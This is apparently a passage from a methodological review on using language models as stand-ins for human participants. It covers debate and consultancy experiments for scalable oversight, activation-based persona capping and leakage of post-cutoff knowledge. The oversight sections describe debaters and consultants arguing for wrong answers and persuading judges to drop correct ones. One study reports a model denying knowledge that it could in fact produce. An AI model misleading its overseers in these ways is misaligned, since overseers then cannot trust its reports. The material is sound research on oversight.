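A single small model also can't stand in for a group of people who make different mistakes. Suppose eleven people vote on a two-option question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens with probability

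Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.75,

where k runs from 6 to 11. The group is right about 75% of the time because one person's mistake often cancels out against someone else's correct answer. If the eleven voters are copies that always give the same answer, there is nothing to cancel, so the majority is right 60% of the time.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of a model won't always agree. But each copy still favours the same answers, which limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose the model favours the right answer on two thirds of the questions and a wrong one on the rest, and each copy gives the favoured answer 80% of the time. One copy is then right 60% of the time, like a person in the first example. A vote of eleven copies nearly always produces the favoured answer, so the group is right about 66% of the time. Adding more copies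 cannot raise this above 67%, whereas a thousand independent voters who were each right 60% of the time would almost never be wrong as a group.

Statisticians express the same idea as an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between two voters' results. In this example ρ is one third, so a thousand copies give about as much information on each question as three independent voters. An experimenter who treats them as a thousand people will be far too confident in her results.

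Acquaye and colleagues found something similar in simulated maths classes. When Gemma 2 9B played the pupils, increasing the class from 50 to 100 raised the fourth-grade correlation from 0.62 to 0.67, but going from 100 to 300 added only 0.02. Giving the 50 pupils different names raised the correlation to 0.72, more than expanding the class to 300 did. The names may have added useful variety, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may instead have acted out stereotypes about people with those names, or responded to a more specific prompt.

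Using several models is a more obvious way to get different mistakes. Averaging three Gemma models raised the correlation by about 0.04 or 0.05 over the best single model in each grade, so even closely related models don't make exactly the same errors. But different models are more alike than different people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with the difficulty real students experienced, especially among the more capable models. Weaker models agreed less, but much of the variation they added was noise.

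The researchers combined models' difficulty ratings for SAT maths questions, adding the best models first. The correlation with human difficulty rose from 0.56 with one model to 0.66 with 14, then fell as they added weaker ones. On the medical exam, adding weaker models lowered the correlation almost from the start. These figures concern ratings of difficulty, not wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how a simulated crowd would vote. They do suggest that simply adding more small models, however varied, won't make the group answer like a human crowd.

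### Better assistants as simulated users

Exam answers reveal little about how a participant will behave in conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) is about simulated users who ask an AI assistant for help. Researchers usually create such users by prompting a model trained as an assistant. Naous and colleagues argue that this training makes the simulated users less realistic, because it teaches a model to cooperate and write complete, tidy messages, while real users leave things out and reveal what they want gradually.

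They therefore trained models to predict what the person in a conversation would write next, using about 344,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised each person's general aim without the details, and the models received this summary along with the conversation so far. The researchers also added a marker at the end of each conversation so the models could learn when people stop. They started from base versions of Llama with one and eight billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants. Starting from the assistant versions gave worse results.

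They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted real users' messages in a separate set of conversations. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the real words a higher probability. The larger user model scored 7.4 and the smaller one 10.3. Among the ordinary Llama assistants, the one-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 and the eight-billion-parameter model 36.3, so the larger assistant was worse at predicting what users would write.

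Six more tests examined what the simulated users wrote. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better except for overlap with the summary. "Seems human" is the average probability that a human wrote the text, as estimated by AI-detection software.

| Test | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | User model 1B | User model 8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 81.4 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
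| Overlap with the summary | 15.7 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending at the right point | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 63.5 | – |
| Seems human | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeping to the user's role | 77.6 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 55.0 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 | – |

Naous and colleagues say that better assistants make worse simulated users. They write that the larger model won only one of the six tests in the Llama pair and two in the GPT-4o pair, but their published scores show it winning three in each pair, although two of the Llama wins are tiny. The results support only the weaker conclusion that making an assistant larger doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user. Size did help among the models trained as users, where the larger one won all six tests.

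The role-keeping test is the most relevant to known answers. A simulated user asked the assistant a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The researchers then counted how often the user suggested one. When playing the user, GPT-4o did so in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o-mini. The larger Llama assistant model also did so more often than the smaller one. This differs from Xu and colleagues' finding that more capable models usually leaked less when they played pupils with detailed profiles. The test counts any suggested answer, right or wrong, so it measures a return to the assistant's habit of answering questions more than knowledge. Training a model on users' messages doesn't remove facts from it, but may make it less likely to volunteer them.

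The choice of simulated user also changed how good an assistant appeared. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when the eight-billion-parameter user model did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, and it may be. The smaller model revealed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and added demands that weren't part of the task in 44% of conversations. Some real users do this too, but the study did not have real people attempt the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the drop reflects realistic behaviour and how much comes from a small model's errors.

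A simulated user can also be useful without writing much like a person. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated them. Simulated users did the same tasks, and a language model rated their conversations. GPT-4o played all the simulated users, so the results compare prompts rather than models. Adding a profile of each person raised the rank correlation between the language model's ratings and the human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

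These correlations come from 27 combinations of assistant and type of task. In maths, each assistant appears once for each of three difficulty levels. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on harder problems, that could produce some of the correlation, even if they disagree about which assistant is best.

In maths tutoring, the most useful part of the profile described how the person communicated, including how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. A profile could also include GPT-4o's estimate of which concepts the person understood. But GPT-4o drew all of this from the person's real conversation with an assistant, so this method, like the one in *HACHIMI-II*, needs records of real people.

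## Do weak models respond to arguments and help as uninformed people do?

Researchers who study debate between AI systems have used weak models to stand in for uninformed people for several years. They study how people could supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, testing their ideas on questions with known answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge will find the truth more often than she would alone.

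The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers typically have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, in which the AI system is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts work with the system, and researchers use the experts' answers to judge how well they did. Researchers often save money and time by replacing the non-experts with a weak model and the experts with an answer key. The weak model is then a deliberately ignorant participant, and it's a useful stand-in only if it responds to arguments as a person would.

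### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept judges ignorant by letting only the debaters read the text, a science-fiction story typically about 5,000 words long. Each question about the story came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, so they could not pass off invented passages as real.

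The researchers also ran two baselines. A "naive" judge provided the closed-book baseline, which would have exposed any model that had learned the stories in training. An "expert" judge read the whole story. The table shows how often the judges were right. (The expert figure for people comes from an earlier study and is probably a little low.)

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
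|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The models' naive score was close to chance, so they were ignorant of the stories. But they weren't weak in other ways. The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also the debater in the main debates.

Debate helped both groups by 28 points, but consultancy helped people by 18 points and models by only 6. If Khan and colleagues had tested only models, they would have got the benefit of debate about right but badly underestimated the benefit of consultancy. The matching 28 points may be partly luck, since the people and the models did not answer all the same questions. The researchers also selected the people, training 30 recruits and keeping the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their choices well.

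### Judges that are weaker as well as uninformed

Future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared information gaps with capability gaps. Three of its nine sets of questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models took turns as judge.

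Debate beat consultancy in both kinds of task. A judge can also answer alone, and the table compares debate with that option on the text-only tasks.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Worse than answering alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Gain | Small gain |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gain | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gain | Worse than answering alone |

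Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with debate when nothing was hidden from them, probably for opposite reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them, but they could still persuade it to abandon right answers. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, and Kenton and colleagues suspect it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

Like the other judges, Gemma 7B did best when it read the article itself. It could find an answer in the article but couldn't extract one from two debaters who disagreed about it. An experimenter who wants to use a small model as a reader could run the same comparison. If the model improves when given the source but not when given the advice, that doesn't show the advice is bad.

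Another explanation, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models because companies train them mainly to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't help and often hurt. They suggest that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

In another test, the consultant argued for the answer it believed. It was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text-only questions, and the judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Judges like these would appear quite accurate, but only because the consultant was usually right, like the reader in the hundred-question experiment who scores 80 by accepting every recommendation.

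All four judges are now more than two years old, and current models of Gemma 7B's size are considerably better, so a small model today might benefit more from a debate.

### People and models judge the same debates

A more recent experiment put people and models through nearly the same procedure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

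The researchers first asked each person a general question about the subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that roughly half the people held the true general belief and half the false one. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read one debate and chose again.

The study included 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 41.3% chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did: 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. In a separate group of 80, who had a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

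The 16-point gain from debate may overstate the typical effect. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. One group of 127 people rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and another of 105 rose from 50.5% to 54.3%, although neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, about 10 points. The group that gained 16 points started unusually low. When people are mostly guessing, an unluckily low first score tends to be followed by a more typical one, which would add to the apparent gain.

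Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something or merely accepted a claim. After the debate, 89 people answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their original question. This improvement would be good evidence of learning if it held in general, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### What the capable judges already knew

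The five proprietary models had far less to learn, because they were already right 85 to 93% of the time before the debates. The table shows how their answers changed afterward. The last two columns, which we calculated from the published percentages, show how many wrong answers each judge corrected and how many right answers it gave up.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
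|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, headline group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
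| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 as a model whose accuracy fell, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

In the last two columns, four of the five models corrected their wrong answers about as often as people did, or more often, although the paper's title suggests that people can correct their judgments and weaker models can't. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up its right answers at about the same rate as the headline group. Its score fell while theirs rose partly because it had many more right answers to lose.

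The result depends on how accurate people are at the start. Suppose people who start at 85% changed their answers at the headline group's rates. In every hundred answers, they would correct 35% of the 15 wrong ones, gaining about 5, and lose 11% of the 85 right ones, or about 9. Their score would fall by roughly 4 points, so debate would appear to harm them.

Real people who knew 85% of the answers would probably do better than this, because someone who knows an answer gives it up less easily than someone who guessed it. But the calculation shows that we can't compare a judge who starts at 41% with one who starts at 85% by the change in their scores alone.

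Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models' prior knowledge left little room for improvement. They point out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study could not have known the answers, started near chance and gained much more. This difference in prior knowledge is probably the best explanation for the two studies' different results.

The few questions the capable models missed may also be unusual. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no experts in the subjects checked them. One statement they labelled false is that nobody has yet made a human organ by 3D bioprinting, but whether it is false depends on what counts as an organ. If a model disagrees with a doubtful answer key and doesn't change its answer, the experimenter will count that as a failure to learn.

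### Small judges and the order of the arguments

The three small open models come closest to deliberately ignorant participants, and they did worst. They scored between 68% and 74% before reading the debates, so they weren't ignorant either. All three models' scores fell after they read the debates, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues showed every debate to the models twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. The order greatly affected the small models. The table gives the scores for each order where the researchers report them.

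| Judge | Before | After | True side first | True side second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 83.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 67.7% | 27.3% |

Llama would have appeared to gain 9 points from debate if the true side had always come first, and to lose 32 if it had always come second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference for the first argument when tested with assigned beliefs.

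A simple calculation suggests that the order of the sides accounts for almost all of Llama's decline. Suppose Llama picked whichever side came first in 41% of the debates (the difference between its two scores) and was right 74.4% of the time in the others, as it was before the debates. Picking the first side would be right half the time, so its overall score would be 0.41 × 50% + 0.59 × 74.4%, or about 64%, close to its actual score of 62.8%. On this reading, the debates did not help Llama, and it changed its answers mostly because of which side came first.

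The same calculation predicts a score of about 63% for Gemma, but Gemma scored only 47.5%. The debates must have lowered its score in some other way too, perhaps because the false arguments were more convincing to it.

Showing both orders cancels the position bias in the average score, but a judge that decides two fifths of its cases by position still can't respond to the quality of the advice in those cases. This further reduces any measured difference between good and bad advice, even on questions the model knows nothing about.

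The people in this experiment knew less than the small models, scoring about 50% before the debates, but they made better use of the arguments and their scores improved. A small model cast as an uninformed adult would therefore know more than intended and be worse at using the arguments than the person it stands in for.

### Giving a model a false belief

Carro and colleagues knew that the models would have learned many of the answers, so they also tried to give the models false beliefs. The simplest method was to tell the judge that it had a certain prior belief about the subject and should respond "authentically" from that perspective. They ran each model once with the true general belief and once with the false one.

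This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average score before the debates to 52.3%, close to chance, but the model mostly answered according to its assigned belief. It was right 91.4% of the time with the true belief and 13.1% of the time with the false one. An experimenter who looked only at the average would mistake it for an ignorant participant. The corresponding figures for people in the headline group were 61.7% and 20.0%, so their general beliefs predicted their specific answers less closely.

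The next table shows what debate did to the judges with false beliefs.

| Judge with a false belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 13.5% |

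When GPT-5.2 was assigned no belief, it corrected 43% of its own mistakes after a debate and changed almost none of its right answers. When it was assigned a false belief, the same debates made it less accurate. An assigned belief therefore doesn't work like the model's own mistakes, and it may not work like a person's mistakes either.

The wording of the prompts probably contributed. After the debate, the instructions told the judge to use only its assigned belief and the arguments, and to ignore its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues admit that a model may find these instructions contradictory. A model that keeps giving the false answer may be unconvinced by the arguments, or it may be convinced but still treat the wrong answer as part of its role.

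Improvement is just as ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time before anyone gave it a false belief. When its score rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, the arguments may have persuaded it, or the permission to change its mind may have let it use what it already knew. Similarly, Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical personas often dropped their false beliefs at the first challenge. The experimenter can't tell these explanations apart without a control, such as giving the model the same permission and an argument with no relevant content.

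The researchers also tried to change the open models from the inside, with a method they call persona capping. They first had each model answer 50 science-related questions as a certain kind of person, such as an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying. They then compared the model's average internal activity in that role with its activity as an ordinary assistant. The difference gives a direction, v, that represents the role. While the model judged a debate, they adjusted its activity h at eight consecutive layers by the rule

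h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how strongly the role is present, and τ is a minimum taken from the model's earlier answers in that role. If the measure falls below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing.

Persona capping did little to create false beliefs in Llama and Qwen, which still chose the true statement about two thirds of the time when they were supposed to believe the false one. Gemma did adopt the false belief, but it also lost accuracy when the researchers gave it a role that was meant to be well informed, scoring 61.5% compared with 72.3% with no role. The written instruction worked better, and adding the other methods to it made no significant difference.

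All these methods leave the model with a wrong answer. A person who knows nothing about a subject has no wrong answer to give up, so she may be easier to teach than a model or a person with a false belief. In the hundred-question experiment, readers with assigned false beliefs could help test whether advice corrects misconceptions, but they would be poor substitutes for uninformed readers.

### Votes and discussions

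People made different enough mistakes after a debate that combining their answers helped. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The share of groups with a majority for the true statement rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's answers, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5% of the time before debating and 53.8% after, a change that could be chance. Using seven copies instead of three made no reliable difference. The researchers had assigned the beliefs so that one side always had a majority of one, and the majority usually won. After the debate, panels with mostly true beliefs were right 95.5% of the time. Panels with mostly false beliefs were right 12.1% of the time both before and after it, whereas human groups with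 mostly false beliefs improved from 19.4% to 41.7%.

When seven judges drawn from five different models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the earlier point that copies of one model share their mistakes. But the mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so we can't tell whether the personas or the models caused the improvement.

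Confidence was also related to accuracy differently in people and in the simulated judges. Among people who had read a debate, those who reported at least 85 confidence were right 75% of the time. Among the Claude judges with false beliefs, those who answered correctly were less confident than those who answered incorrectly. A simulated study of whether people know when to trust their own judgment would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from a real one.

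### When can we carry an effect over to people?

Simulated readers can be useful even if they don't behave exactly like people, because we could correct for the difference if we knew how their answers related to people's. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when such a correction is valid. An A/B test randomly assigns people to one of two versions of something, such as a web page, and compares the results. The researchers wanted to know when a company could run the test on language models instead.

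In medical trials, statisticians use the word "surrogate" for a quick measure that substitutes for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. Here the model's response is the surrogate for a person's response.

Let W be the version a reader sees, X what we know about the reader, Y the person's response and Y* the model's response. We begin with an experiment in which both people and models have responded, and use it to estimate the calibration function

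μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*].

This is the average human response for a given kind of reader and a given model response. We can then run a new experiment on models alone, convert each response with μ, and estimate the human effect as

E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0].

Suppose that in an earlier experiment, people were right 70% of the time on questions that their simulated counterparts got right, and 40% of the time on the others. New advice raises the simulated counterparts' accuracy from 50% to 60%. Before the advice, we would expect people to score 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. Afterwards, we would expect 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, a gain of 3 points compared with 10 in the simulation.

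This correction depends on two conditions. One is surrogacy, which means that once we know X and the model's response, knowing which version the person saw tells us nothing more about their response. Surrogacy fails if the advice affects people in ways the model's answers don't reflect. For example, a clear explanation might convince people but have no effect on a small model that chooses whichever argument comes first. No calibration could recover the explanation's effect, because the model would give the same answers without it.

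The other condition is comparability, meaning that the relationship between model and human responses stays the same in the new experiment. In the example, the 70% and 40% figures must hold for the new advice as well as the old. The old experiment must also cover the kinds of readers and responses that appear in the new one.

Persson and colleagues propose a test of surrogacy that uses past experiments. The experimenter fits μ on some of the human data and predicts the rest. If the average prediction error in either version differs clearly from zero, she should reject surrogacy, provided she has estimated μ well. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that the method will work on something new. In one of their computer simulations, surrogacy held for two old treatments but failed for a new one, and the calibrated estimate missed the new treatment's true effect of 0.72 by 0.14.

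### Recovering 39% of an effect

The researchers then tried the method on real headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. They picked 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Question headlines lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions of each headline's click rate, the reduction was 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

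Persson and colleagues report that flexible calibration methods closed the gap. Their two best estimates were 0.079 and 0.072 points, or 68% and 62% of the human effect. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that it is gone. A simple linear calibration recovered only 48% of the human effect.

They attribute the shortfall in the raw predictions to random variation in the model's answers, but it is more likely that GPT-4o-mini underestimated the effect of question headlines. Random errors should largely cancel out across 417 pairs of headlines. Random variation does make calibration harder, because it obscures the relationship between model and human responses. If it is as large as the real differences among the model's average responses, a linear calibration will recover only half of the effect. Averaging ten answers for each case raises this to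 about 91%.

The 39% can't be used to convert model results into human ones in general, because it comes from one fairly old model and one feature of headlines. The model also predicted the behaviour of a typical reader rather than playing the part of one, and Zheng and colleagues found that models do these two tasks differently.

The debate experiments suggest that no single factor would convert effects on models into effects on people, even within one study. We can calculate this factor for each kind of help by dividing its effect on people by its effect on models.

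| Study | Help | Effect on people | Effect on models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | +28 | +28 | 1.0 |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | +18 | +6 | 3.0 |
| Carro and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 4) | Debate | +16.3 | −6.3 | −2.6 |
| Carro and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 4) | Consultancy | −2.5 | −7.8 | 0.3 |

In Khan and colleagues' study, an experimenter who calibrated her models on debate and applied the result to consultancy would have been wrong by a factor of three. In the other study, she would have predicted that consultancy helps people by 20 points, but it had no detectable effect. Some of these effects are small and uncertain, and a calibration that used more information about each question might do better than a single ratio. Still, debate and consultancy are closely related, and many new kinds of help will be less similar to anything in the experimenter's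 past data.

She can reduce this risk with a small pilot study on people. Persson and colleagues weigh the cost of a pilot against the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose 100,000 people will receive the new advice, and choosing wrongly would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 pence, or £10,000 in all. A pilot with 300 people at £2 each costs £600, so it's worth running if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than 6 percentage points.

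## How can the answer be kept from a capable model?

Small models are poor at using arguments, and capable models know too many answers. An experimenter can avoid both problems by using a capable model and controlling what she asks and shows it, as Khan and colleagues did when they hid the stories from their judges. She can also ask about things the model cannot have learned, split the facts among several participants, limit how much of a text the model retains, or have a second model screen its answers.

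### Invented facts

If an experimenter invents a lighthouse and asks who its last keeper was, even a capable model won't know, because it can't have learned the answer in training. This works only if the invented fact is new, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

A model can easily write thousands of such facts. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote questions on 100 topics, including fictional lighthouses and their keepers. The researchers told it to avoid real people and places and used a program to reject duplicates, but they did not check whether anything it invented actually existed. Even if nothing did, a model tends to invent names to which it assigns high probability, so a reader played by the same model might guess some of the answers.

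Fictional things can also be well known. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates newly made-up statements from statements about existing fiction, such as the meanings of words in Dothraki, a language from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Much of that fiction was probably in the models' training data.

Invented facts can also end up in a model's training data once they are published. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents about fictional events, written to look like web pages, along with questions about them. The dataset suits its intended purpose of studying how models memorise facts, but a model trained after 2025 may have been trained on it. An experimenter who needs models that don't know the answers should therefore write her own questions and keep them private until she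 has finished.

Invented facts create another problem for experiments on advice. If the adviser's word is the only evidence about the lighthouse keeper, readers have no reason to reject any recommendation. The experimenter has to supply other evidence, such as pages from an invented logbook, that would let a careful reader catch a mistake.

### Events after training

An experimenter who wants real-world questions can ask about events that happened after the model's training ended. The developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains that developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to promise that the model has seen nothing later. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and data on users' preferences, collected afterwards, can contain traces of later events. Some developers,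 such as Mistral, give no cutoff.

A model's own account of its cutoff is no better. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it said the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November. The researchers can't confirm that this was leakage, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. But its first answer clearly left out information it could produce.

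The safest choice is to use events after the model's release, since developers rarely change a model's weights without giving it a new version number. Events a few months after the stated training cutoff would probably also work, but developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the two choices may differ little. The experimenter should also control the whole prompt. Anthropic reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff, through the Claude app's standing instructions, that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025. If the model can search the web, limiting the results by date isn't enough. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, still returned pages about American politics, apparently because the search engine associated the phrase with politics after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

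Even a model that has never seen the outcome may be able to work it out from the question. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question written in 2021, asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date and assumes the question has been settled can infer that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions that could have been settled either way by the date of the test.

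Questions written from news reports have a different flaw, which is that their details can reveal the answer. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers used such shortcuts to reach more than 80% accuracy on the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

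A model's training data can also include forecasts of an outcome, even if it doesn't include the outcome itself. People on the prediction site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained on their bets and comments would start with the crowd's estimate, so its closed-book baseline could be well above 50%. That may suit an experimenter simulating people who follow the news, but not one who wants uninformed readers.

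### One writer or several participants

In a simulation with several people, the experimenter can show each participant only what its character would know. Many early simulations instead had a single model write everyone's lines. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this difference matters, using two now very old models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The characters had private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller wanted $100.

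In one version, a single model saw both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two copies of the model took turns, each seeing only its own character's goal. A third version also used two copies but let each see both goals. GPT-4 rated the characters as achieving their goals much better when a single model wrote the conversation than when two copies each saw only their own character's goal.

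When the characters had to find a mutual friend, letting the two copies see each other's information raised their scores to about the single writer's level, so missing information explains most of the difference. In bargaining, sharing information did not raise scores to that level. The single writer always had its characters reach a deal, while separate participants tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Using a single writer therefore removed the characters' conflicting interests as well as their ignorance.

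Human raters more often judged the single writer's conversations more natural than those between separate participants. The researchers think the separate participants' wordiness probably contributed to this. An experimenter who chose a method by reading transcripts would therefore have picked the one in which every participant secretly had all the information.

### Clues that a group has to pool

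Since the 1980s, psychologists have used tasks called hidden profiles to study how groups share information. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that only individual members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 such tasks built for language models.

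In one, four agents must choose between three places during a disaster. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

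Each agent in these tasks gets only some of the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's facts. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed. Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 80.7% when one agent had all the facts, but only 30.1% after a discussion between agents who each had some of them.

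The agents could use the clues but often failed to mention them. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent state all its facts at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. A milder rule, that each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason to doubt the leading option, raised it to 80.0%. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, also improved accuracy on tasks of this kind by having a controller choose who spoke next and what to ask them. A simulated group's score therefore depends heavily on its discussion rules, even when the information gaps stay the same.

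People also pool clues badly, but not as badly as GPT-4.1. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the model.

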